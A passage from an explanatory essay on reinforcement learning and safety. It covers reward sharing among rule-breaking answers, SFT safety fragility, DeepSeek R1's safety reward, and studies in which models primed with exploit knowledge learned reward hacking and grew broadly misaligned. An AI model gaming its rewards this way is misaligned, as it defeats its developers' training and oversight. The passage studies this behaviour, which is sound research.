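For example, suppose that in a group of eight answers, two break a rule and succeed, one succeeds within the rules, and five fail. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each success gets an advantage of 0.625, so two thirds of the positive advantage goes to answers that break the rule. If a penalty cancels the reward for those two answers, the one that succeeded within the rules gets 0.875 and every other answer gets $-0.125$.

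*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), by contrast, argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as for mathematics and code, maintains a model's safety guardrails. The two findings are compatible if unsafe behaviour doesn't help the model earn those rewards. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon doesn't lower a model's score on a mathematics problem, but staying within its permissions can make an agent's task harder.

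Safety taught by SFT may be fragile to begin with. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the benefit of one set of safety examples varied between model families, and that some other sets greatly reduced reasoning ability. It reports a better balance between safety and reasoning when reinforcement learning teaches safety directly. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes research in which small amounts of further fine-tuning undid safety training. One proposed explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The fine-tuning was not specifically reinforcement learning, but any training that changes how answers begin could weaken refusals that depend on their opening words.

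Developers can include safety in the reward, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training. It scored answers to safety-related prompts with a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled safe or unsafe, and it set no separate safety budget. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model. The company rates R1's safety as moderate on its own and higher with an external risk-control system.

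### Knowledge of exploits as a prior

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of exploits, then trained them with reinforcement learning in production environments. The models learned to use the exploits and also became misaligned in ways that went beyond cheating on the training tasks.

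The knowledge came from documents or prompts, not from demonstrations of the tasks. It was a looser kind of prior than a cloned policy or a skill model, because it described an option but included no runs that used it. The study doesn't show that demonstrations of honest work lead to misalignment, and it didn't test the effect of recorded examples of cheating.

Even so, knowledge of an exploit can speed up learning in the same way as a good demonstration. Suppose a model tries an exploit once in a million answers. At 512 answers per step, as in R1-Zero's training, it would take about 2,000 steps on average to find it. If a document makes the model try the exploit once in a thousand answers, it would take about two steps. Wrong sums disappeared during training because they earned no reward, but a working exploit earns full reward, so training strengthens it like any other successful behaviour.

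Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, followed up the study outside Anthropic's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code, data and models, which lets other researchers examine the effect. A more immediate problem for developers is that checking demonstrations for cheating would not catch this kind of prior. A model may have read a web page describing an exploit long before anyone collected the demonstrations, and such a page contains no recorded cheating.
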